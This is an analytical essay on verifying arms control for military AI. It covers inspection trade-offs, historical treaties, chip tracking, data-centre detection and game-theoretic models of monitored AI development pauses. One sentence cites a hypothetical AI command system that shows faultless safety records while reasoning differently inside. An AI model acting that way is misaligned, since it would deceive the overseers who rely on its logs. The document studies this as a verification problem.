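If the major powers agreed on a limit, each would want evidence that the others were keeping it. A state that intends to comply could provide that evidence by letting foreign inspectors into its bases and factories. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that inspectors can observe arming but not a leader's resolve. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, secret arming would be almost impossible and the rival would not need to trust anyone. Fear of secret cheating can therefore explain the rarity of arms control only if something also stops states from admitting inspectors.

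Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring that proves a state's compliance can also reveal facts useful for attacking or outdoing it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also finds out where its radar, fuel and guards are.

### When no amount of monitoring is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B might arm and state A monitors it. In each round, A either proposes how to divide whatever they dispute or starts a costly conflict, which can be a war or an arms race. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept A's terms and whether to try to arm in secret. If B stays closed, A has to rely on its own spies and satellites. If B opens up, A is more likely to notice an attempt to arm, but A would also do better in a conflict with B.

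A deal between two states, A and B, has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B does not try. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much about B that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose that lasting peace is worth 100 points for states A and B to share, and that the discount factor is 0.9 a year. A conflict now would give A 55 points and B 40. A year of secret arming lowers B's payoff by 1 point and has a 10% chance of success, after which B could expect 80 points from a conflict. A's own satellites would catch an attempt 20% of the time. Inspections can raise that detection rate, but every 10 percentage points they add would shift 1 point from B to A in a conflict.

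If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, A could offer B up to 45 points, since A would get 55 by fighting. B would then give up 1 point to cheat for a year, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10% × 35, or 3.15 points. If the attempt failed and A noticed, B would lose the 5 extra points it gets from the deal compared with fighting. That penalty deters B if the chance of detection is above 53%. But inspections also strengthen A, so A offers B less, and the chance of detection needed to deter B rises to about 63%.

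B can also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 42.9 points to it. Any deal must give B at least that much, so A can get at most 57.1. Once the chance of detection passes about 41%, A could get more than 57.1 by attacking.

| Chance of detecting an attempt to arm | What A could get from a conflict | Is B deterred from cheating? | Would A keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55 | No | Yes |
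| 40% | 57 | No | Yes |
| 60% | 59 | No | No |
| 80% | 61 | Yes | No |
| 100% | 63 | Yes | No |

No level of monitoring meets both requirements. If inspections exposed only a fifth as much, any chance of detection above 55% would support a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring exposed nothing beyond compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would immediately see B start to arm and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by signing.

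That result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the states can divide the gains in any proportion, so unlike Fearon's bargainers, they never deadlock over terms. The second is that more access can always make detection nearly certain. This second assumption is more realistic for missiles than for software, since a government could hide a copy of a banned program on a single disk.

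The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Factories that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, slow and few. Turning that material into a bomb takes little space, and a state can disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing at any military base. A ban on building bombs would therefore need far more intrusive inspections than a ban on making the material. The trade-off also depends on the state being monitored. Inspectors learn little that is new in a country with a free press where civilian firms own the relevant sites, but they may learn a great deal in one where the army runs the factories and the government hides its weaknesses. The same inspection of an AI company could therefore alarm Beijing more than Washington.

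### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They chose these settings because the periods, weapons and states differ widely. These arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important, though the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. Because Coe and Vaynman knew the outcomes in advance, the cases are better evidence of how the trade-off works than of how often it decides the result.

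Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The presidential palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

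Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account, since officials discussed whether accepting inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam throughout. If Washington would not have accepted any deal that left Saddam in power, the case was partly Deadlock, and safer inspections would not have prevented the war.

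Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. The limits needed no inspectors because battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in open shipyards. An official wrote in 1921 that if one country started an extra ship, "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" about it. Rivals would then have years to respond before the ship was ready. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought such an excess would matter little.

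Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and any country with conscription had a reserve of trained men. Monitoring was still possible, as Allied inspectors had shown by supervising German disarmament after 1919. But Britain refused similar inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

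In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that conference records and internal British and American discussions offer little support for another possible explanation, that governments wanted to limit only offensive weapons. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. Easy monitoring helps explain why a naval limit was possible, but inspections could not have resolved the resentment over ratios that led Japan to leave.

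Coe and Vaynman compare two failed Cold War negotiations with two later successes over similar weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept such inspections itself. SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspectors. By then satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

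Satellites could not keep track of the intermediate-range missiles that the superpowers gave up in 1987, because the missiles travelled on trucks. In the early 1980s American negotiators had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", which would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about a factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. American engineers solved that problem with a kind of X-ray scanner at the factory gate. It measured the second stage of each missile inside its closed container, which was enough to tell the two types apart without revealing much else. The Soviets still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

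Soviet politics had changed as well as the scanner. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, and political leaders had concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide disorder in the army. The head of the General Staff objected in 1986 that foreign inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame". Governments can also propose inspections they do not want. The United States sometimes did so because it expected the Soviets to refuse and expected to gain moral credit when they did. A negotiator who hears that inspections would endanger national security should therefore ask which secret is at risk, and whether a narrower inspection would protect it.

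### Telling military technology from civilian

Aircraft factories caused trouble between the wars because the same machines could serve an airline or an air force. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. They propose two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Inspectors need to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes more secrets if the technology is also highly integrated.

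Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Fewest obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships, artillery and aircraft. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements often need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and modern biotechnology and space technology. Almost no agreements |

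They call the last group the "dead zone". Its one exception, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme.

Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can enter the dead zone. The first satellites had a few specialised purposes, and American intelligence could usually identify them. By the late 1970s, satellites served both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites could reveal too much about American space systems.

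Nuclear power stations are just as hard to distinguish from parts of a weapons programme, yet many countries let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration, meaning that inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those about nuclear technology.

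The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases, and limits in the dead zone may have failed for other reasons. The two scales also overlap with Coe and Vaynman's explanation of SALT I. Satellites improved in the same years that the Soviet Union moved its missiles into silos, which made them look different from space rockets on launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the missiles and space rockets, but better satellites and the move to silos probably made each other more useful.

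### Where military AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI as a whole in the dead zone. The main military uses differ enough to consider separately:

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian? | How widely is it used? | Prospects for verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Often for large aircraft, seldom for small drones; autonomy itself is invisible | Widely, and increasingly, in both armies and businesses | Poor, except for limits on visible features |
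| Military software | Hardly ever | Throughout armies and businesses | Worst of the three |
| Large training projects | They can often find the site, but not its purpose | At a few expensive sites, whose products go everywhere | Best if the limit covers every large project, whatever its purpose |

Vaynman and Volpe list early drones among the distinguishable technologies that states restricted without inspections. Cheap commercial models have since made small military drones hard to distinguish from civilian ones. To learn how autonomous a drone is, an inspector would have to examine its software, and that might reveal how to jam or deceive it.

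Military software is even harder to inspect. A language model on a Pentagon network can be nearly the same product that a bank uses, so an inspector would need to see what people ask it to do, and those requests could include war plans.

Large training projects, in which companies use thousands of chips to create a new model, are more like nuclear plants. They are few, and they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. But nobody can tell from the outside whether the resulting model will write advertisements or choose targets. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic way around the same problem in the 1930s, which was to ban all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would not have needed to tell trucks from troop carriers, but the cost to the economy would have been enormous. A cap on all training above a certain size would work the same way and cost much less, though it would still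 restrict medical and commercial work that threatens nobody. It would also do nothing about models that already exist, and it would bring inspectors close to some of the companies' most valuable secrets.

### Doubts about arms control for advanced AI

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research organisation RAND commissioned the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Its editors report broad agreement among the contributors that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI that matches people at most tasks. Vaynman and Volpe, whose chapter makes the fullest case, reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Checking a general-purpose model would probably mean revealing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose weaknesses in many weapons and businesses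 at once. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter that sharing technology and being open about its development may calm a rival, but also tend to make the rival better able to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that governments keep military AI recognisable. Armed forces could run it on separate hardware or isolated networks, or add technical markers that civilian systems lack. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and impose stricter rules on outsiders. Companies would have reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. The proposal is modelled on the missile silos of the 1970s, which governments built for other reasons but which made military rockets recognisable.

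Each superpower had its own reason to put missiles in recognisable silos, which protected them from attack. The proposed marker on software offers its owner no such benefit, and a government that wanted to hide a targeting system in a commercial data centre would leave the marker out. Separate networks are more promising, since armed forces already isolate secret systems to protect them from spies. Yet the Pentagon's adoption of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok brings military and civilian AI closer together.

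Vaynman and Volpe go too far, however, when they call the obstacles to verifying limits on AI insurmountable. Their own cases include rockets, which became easier to distinguish within a decade, and Coe and Vaynman's model does not require perfect detection. New technical means of checking AI might work for data centres as the scanner did for the missile factory. In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe also suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, because other states can observe the effects of an action without inspecting software. But those states can then respond only after the damage is done.

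### Political upheaval as an opening

Some rivals accept intrusive inspections, while others sign agreements with hardly any monitoring. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes demilitarised zones and limits that victors imposed on defeated enemies. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a change of leader or public unrest makes a state's intentions harder to predict.

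The effect of growing uncertainty about a rival depends on what a government believed before. A government that trusted its rival may have relied on an informal understanding. If it becomes less sure, it "hedges" by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. A government that expected its rival to cheat would have signed nothing, but if it starts to doubt that expectation, it may risk an agreement, though only with intensive monitoring.

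An example with invented payoffs shows why the same kind of doubt can lead to different agreements. Suppose a state gains 4 points from a limit if its rival complies and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Light monitoring takes away 0.2 points and reduces the loss from cheating to 4. Intensive monitoring takes away 1 point, partly because it exposes secrets, and reduces the loss from cheating to 1.

| Chance that the rival will comply | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
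|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.75 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Agreement with light monitoring |
| 50% | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Agreement with intensive monitoring |
| 10% | −5.0 | −3.4 | −1.5 | No agreement |

The 1987 missile treaty is Vaynman's main example of a risk. At a meeting with Ronald Reagan that September, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides agree.

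Vaynman's 2014 doctoral thesis, also called *Enemies in Agreement*, tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. It found that leadership changes and unrest each made an agreement more likely, even after controlling for other influences. The book adds case studies of India and Pakistan in 1999, Egypt and Israel in 1979, and Iran's nuclear deal in 2015. India and Pakistan's Lahore Declaration, an example of hedging, shows how little an agreement may achieve, since the two countries were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir within months.

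New leaders may also bring agreements because they want them, and in Gorbachev's case it is hard to separate the effect of his wishes from that of American uncertainty about Soviet aims. Since political upheaval is common and arms control is rare, most upheavals must pass without an agreement. The practical lesson for officials working on military AI is to have a detailed inspection plan ready before the next upheaval. The American laboratory that developed ways to monitor missile factories began specific designs in 1986, the year before the treaty.

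### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. On Vaynman and Volpe's scales, long-range nuclear missiles should be among the easiest weapons to limit.

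Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect air bases that he said Ukraine had attacked with Western help. If he was sincere, the war had made the trade-off more severe, because information that had once been fairly harmless could now be used to guide a drone. But Putin also clearly wanted to punish Washington for supporting Ukraine, and secrecy was a respectable reason he could give for the suspension.

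The trade-off is less useful for explaining why the limits themselves ended. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to the limits without inspections, and in September 2025 Putin offered to do so for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Satellites could still count silos and submarines, as they had in 1972, but not the warheads inside each missile. Monitoring was therefore a real concern, but American critics also objected that the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so a new treaty would have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

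Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 was the kind of political change that Vaynman expects to make agreements more likely, yet no new treaty was in place when New START ended. One failure does not refute a claim about likelihood, but it does suggest that safer inspections would not be enough to secure a limit on military AI, since Washington and Moscow let the limits on nuclear weapons lapse even though those are far easier to count.

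## What inspectors could check, and how soon they must find a breach

Inspectors of military AI could examine chips, data centres, power use, training records, weapon tests and logs of human approval. Chips, buildings and electricity are physical and fairly easy to check, but inspectors would learn little from them about how an army uses its software. Inspectors must also find a breach within the response window, the time after a rival starts to cheat when a state can still protect its position by responding. This window may last years for a battleship but only minutes for a program.

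### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Advanced AI needs specialised chips that only a few factories can make, so the chips are easier to account for than the software they run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, however. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it had looked for just the largest sites.

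Inspectors can visit a site and compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with a register. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such visits as highly effective but intrusive and costly. A dishonest host may still deceive the inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme used non-working replicas to fool inspectors. Inspectors can guard against this by switching on some chips and having each identify itself with a secret digital key that its maker built in.

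The same key allows checks from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a hundredth of a second proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A rough prototype already works on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The method is cheap and reveals almost nothing except the chip's location. But it works only when the chip is running and connected, and a secret military data centre may have no outside connection. Avellar and Grunewald also designed their methods for American exports, where a buyer who refuses the checks risks losing access to more chips. A rival's armed forces would have less to lose by refusing, especially if they used chips made in their own country.

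Visits to declared sites are not enough. As Avellar and Grunewald note, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on them contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, though small ones are harder to spot. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with computing power equal to 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

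The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, while running a finished one in a headquarters takes far fewer, and a drone carries its own processor. Satellites are therefore much more useful for monitoring a limit on training than a limit on military use.

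### What the chips are doing

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that data centres offer no such evidence, because permitted and prohibited computations leave the same physical traces.

Electricity use gives inspectors a rough indication of whether a site is training a large AI model. Training draws high, steady power for a long time, and a meter can record this without exposing the model. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can look much the same, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Programs that combine power readings with data on network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to mislead them. The readings might also reveal when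 a military site was unusually busy, and so give away preparations for an operation.

Inspectors can verify more with training records. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and lists the data used in each interval. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and check that they get the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one falsified interval. Inspectors would also have to compare the computing in the records with the total estimated from the site's power meters, in case the developer had left some computing out of the records.

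*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes this combination among six largely independent ways to verify limits on large-scale AI. Inspectors could also search the training data for prohibited material. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that controls on monitored chips cannot stop work in secret data centres.

Training records contain nearly everything an enemy would want, including the model itself. One proposed solution is to check the records on a neutral group of computers that both sides trust. Ansari judges that such methods still need research because nobody has yet produced a protocol that is both secure and efficient.

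The other five methods that Baker and colleagues describe are security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology. They may also be the most useful for military AI, since an engineer usually knows what a program is for. Their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal or frightened those people are, so they would probably work better in some countries than in others.

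### Why a weapon's outside does not show its autonomy

Two drones can have the same body, camera, radio and processor but differ in their software, perhaps in a single setting, so that one waits for an officer's approval before it attacks and the other doesn't. A radio link does not prove human control, because a drone can carry one and still attack without using it.

Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which inspectors could tell apart by physical measurements such as neutron readings. No equivalent instrument can measure what an AI system will do.

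Watching weapon tests helps a little. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraqi stands for testing missile engines, to confirm that no prohibited work took place there. Cameras or satellites could record how many drones fly in a test and how far they go. But an observer who sees a drone hit a target can't tell whether a person or software chose it, and developers can do much of their testing in simulation. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider inspections of military production highly feasible within two to four years. They expect secrecy and a lack of political will to be large obstacles, and they warn that inspectors may not know which novel weapons to look for.

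If a government lets inspectors examine a drone's software, they can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version. A match proves which program was on the drone at that moment, but the owner could send a different program to the whole fleet an hour later. Missile treaties have less of this problem because rebuilding a missile takes time, workers and a factory.

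Inspectors could check the decision to attack through logs of human approval. For each attack, the system would record what the officer saw, who approved the target and when. Inspectors could spot an officer who approved a new target every 20 seconds. They would also need an independent count of attacks, perhaps from munitions records, to confirm that the log was complete.

A log can't establish that an officer had good information or felt free to refuse. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that presents faultless records of its safety checks while following different reasoning internally. An army might agree to release its logs a year after an operation, when the targets and tactics in them would be less sensitive, but by then it might be too late for other states to respond to a breach.

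The readiness entries in the table's first four rows follow the evidence and ratings in Ansari and Koopmanschap and Barten. The entries in the last two rows are rougher judgements.

| What inspectors examine | What it can prove | Readiness in 2026 | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, identity and rough location of declared chips | Visits are ready; remote location checks need more engineering | Size and place of computing sites |
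| Data centres | That a large site exists | Satellites are ready for sites above about 10 megawatts | Little that a rival could not already see |
| Power use | Roughly how much computing a site does | Ready for rough estimates | How busy a site is, and when |
| Training records | How the developer trained a declared model | Still needs research | Models, data and methods, unless both sides trust the checking equipment |
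| Weapon tests | Numbers, range and some behaviour | Cameras and satellites are ready; ways to judge autonomy are not | Performance and weaknesses |
| Logs of human approval | That somebody approved each recorded attack | Armies could keep them now, but rivals have no agreed way to check them | Targets, tactics and errors |

### Chips that enforce a limit themselves

Some researchers want to build inspection into the hardware with a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, an extra processor that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two kinds of agreement that could use it.

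In an agreement based on verification, the extra processor records the chip's work. It can confirm facts such as how much computing went into a model without disclosing the model. The owner can still break the rule, so compliance depends on how other states would respond if the records showed a breach or stopped arriving. Under an automatic limit, the processor blocks prohibited computations. Governments could change the rules only if all or most of them signed the change with their digital keys.

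An automatic limit would partly replace the enforcer that states lack under anarchy, because no government could abandon it overnight. A state with its own chip industry could build unrestricted chips, but only gradually, so the others would have time to react. Under verification alone, every state would keep its unrestricted computing power and could turn all of it to forbidden work on the day the agreement collapsed.

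Automatic limits have a danger of their own, which is that a state might secretly find a way around them while its rivals' chips still obeyed. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model. Mutual compliance is worth 1 and winning a race is worth *W*, while losing the race and a shared catastrophe are both worth 0. Let *d* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if it doesn't. Cheating does not pay as long as

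*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 74%. Quick detection keeps *q* fairly close to 50%, because the other side soon joins the race. If escaping an automatic limit raised *q* to 80%, cheating would be worthwhile. These values are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. With *W* = 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Giving defeat the same value as catastrophe also makes racing look worse than it would to a government that prefers losing to extinction.

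None of this hardware is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to deploy them widely, so even if firms started promptly, the controls would not be in wide use until the 2030s. Many states would also resist depending on chips that foreigners could restrict.

A guarantee processor might confirm that a drone's software requires a person's approval, but the drone's owner could stop the confirmations at any time. If the processor enforced the rule, the owner might replace it with an unrestricted chip when war broke out. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that a chip could reliably detect that it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone carried packages or bombs.

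### How much monitoring would deter a secret advance

An agreement made before such hardware exists would have to rely on monitoring and retaliation. The simple delay condition for reciprocity assumes that a state discovers cheating after a known number of rounds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan instead treats discovery as random and assigns it a cost.

Two states, a leader and a follower, agree to pause the development of frontier AI for 36 months. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each state (R). A breakout, or secret advance, is worth 3.2 to the state that makes it if the rival does not answer in time (T). A contested race is worth 1.0 to each (P), and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6 (S). If a state discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because a state gets 1.0 by restarting and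 0.6 by waiting.

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The programme stays hidden throughout the window with probability e^(−*mw*), so a cheat expects

1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−*mw*)

Each state prefers to comply if this is no more than 2.5. That requires e^(−*mw*) to be at most 1.5/2.2, or

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

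If inspectors have 12 months to find a breach, their chance of finding it in any given month, *m*, must be at least 0.032, which means that finding one would take 31 months on average. At that minimum, they have only a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a state gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught. Two independent inspection methods would together reach 32% if each had an 18% chance of finding the programme within the year.

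This might not reassure a government, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

Monitoring costs each state 27*m* in Gan's example. Without an agreement each gets 1.0, so neither will sign unless 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1.0. The most either will accept is therefore

*m* = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence, 0.383/*w*, does not exceed 0.0556, which means the window *w* must be at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would exceed either state's gain from the agreement.

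### Why time runs out even if nobody cheats

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind. If it advanced secretly while the leader stood still, it would take 12 months to catch up, so the leader would have that long to respond. Catching up would take longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap narrows.

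During the pause, both states stop developing stronger models but keep adding computing power. Gan assumes that this power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that begins later in the pause starts from the same capability but moves faster.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Better than a race, worth 1.0? |
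|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the two states would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring, even though neither has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as before. An official who tracked only the gap between the two countries' models would miss this change.

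A fixed inspection schedule can fail for the same reason. Finding a breach after ten months is soon enough if it begins at the start of the agreement, but if it begins a year later, the follower would have overtaken the leader by then. Slow decisions also shorten the time the agreement holds. It holds only to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a warning, and only to month 10.9 if it needs two.

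### Making an agreement last longer

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. By then, less of the 36-month pause remains than the follower would need to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window rises to 13.8 months and the states cannot agree even on the first day. Spending on better inspection methods before negotiations begin could therefore determine whether an agreement is possible.

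Shared safety research would also help. Gan considers requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader during the pause. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoffs raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each side will pay for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement holds to month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

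Limiting new chips would address the cause more directly. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only to month 10.9. If neither side could add computing power, the window would not shrink in this model, but the freeze would also restrict civilian work.

Rivals that are more alike have less time to find a breach. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. These two rivals can never reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they can at half that cost. If Chinese and American developers are close in both models and computing power, negotiators should expect to need more monitoring than in the main example.

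### How far to trust the dates

Gan assumes the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Survival is worth 1 and control of the future is worth 4, split equally between the two states unless one breaks out unanswered. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Active development subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Joint restraint is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the state that attempts it. If a breakout were worth 4 instead, the critical window would be about 12.5 months and no agreement could begin.

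The risks in the payoffs are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With risks that high, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Fear of catastrophe may therefore fail to hold an agreement together, because it can weaken the threat that enforces it.

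The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full pause still reaches the final stage of development first. The 18.9-month limit therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to disable its rival's defences.

Finally, the cost of monitoring includes only resources and leaves out the transparency–security trade-off. If the secrets that inspectors learned raised each state's cost by half, the critical window would rise to 10.3 months and the agreement would fail before month 6. The dates are therefore poor forecasts. The shrinking window is a more robust result, since it appears in every variant in which the states have any window at all.

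### Which military limits the timing argument reaches

Gan's pause covers the development of frontier models for any purpose, but does not restrict how armies use the models they already have. The argument also applies to a limit on military AI if the means of breaking the limit grow while states obey it, and if a breach takes time to produce an advantage.

A ban on developing more capable offensive cyber agents would meet both conditions. Such agents depend on general AI models and computing power, so a secret programme that began two years into the ban would probably advance faster than one that began on the first day.

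A ceiling on drones could meet them too, with factories taking the place of computing power. Suppose a lead of 60 drone swarms would be decisive and a rival could secretly build five a month. The response window is then 12 months. If growth in civilian drone production lets the rival build ten a month two years later, the window shrinks to six months, even though both sides have kept to the ceiling. An annual inspection would catch a breach just in time at first, but could later come six months too late.

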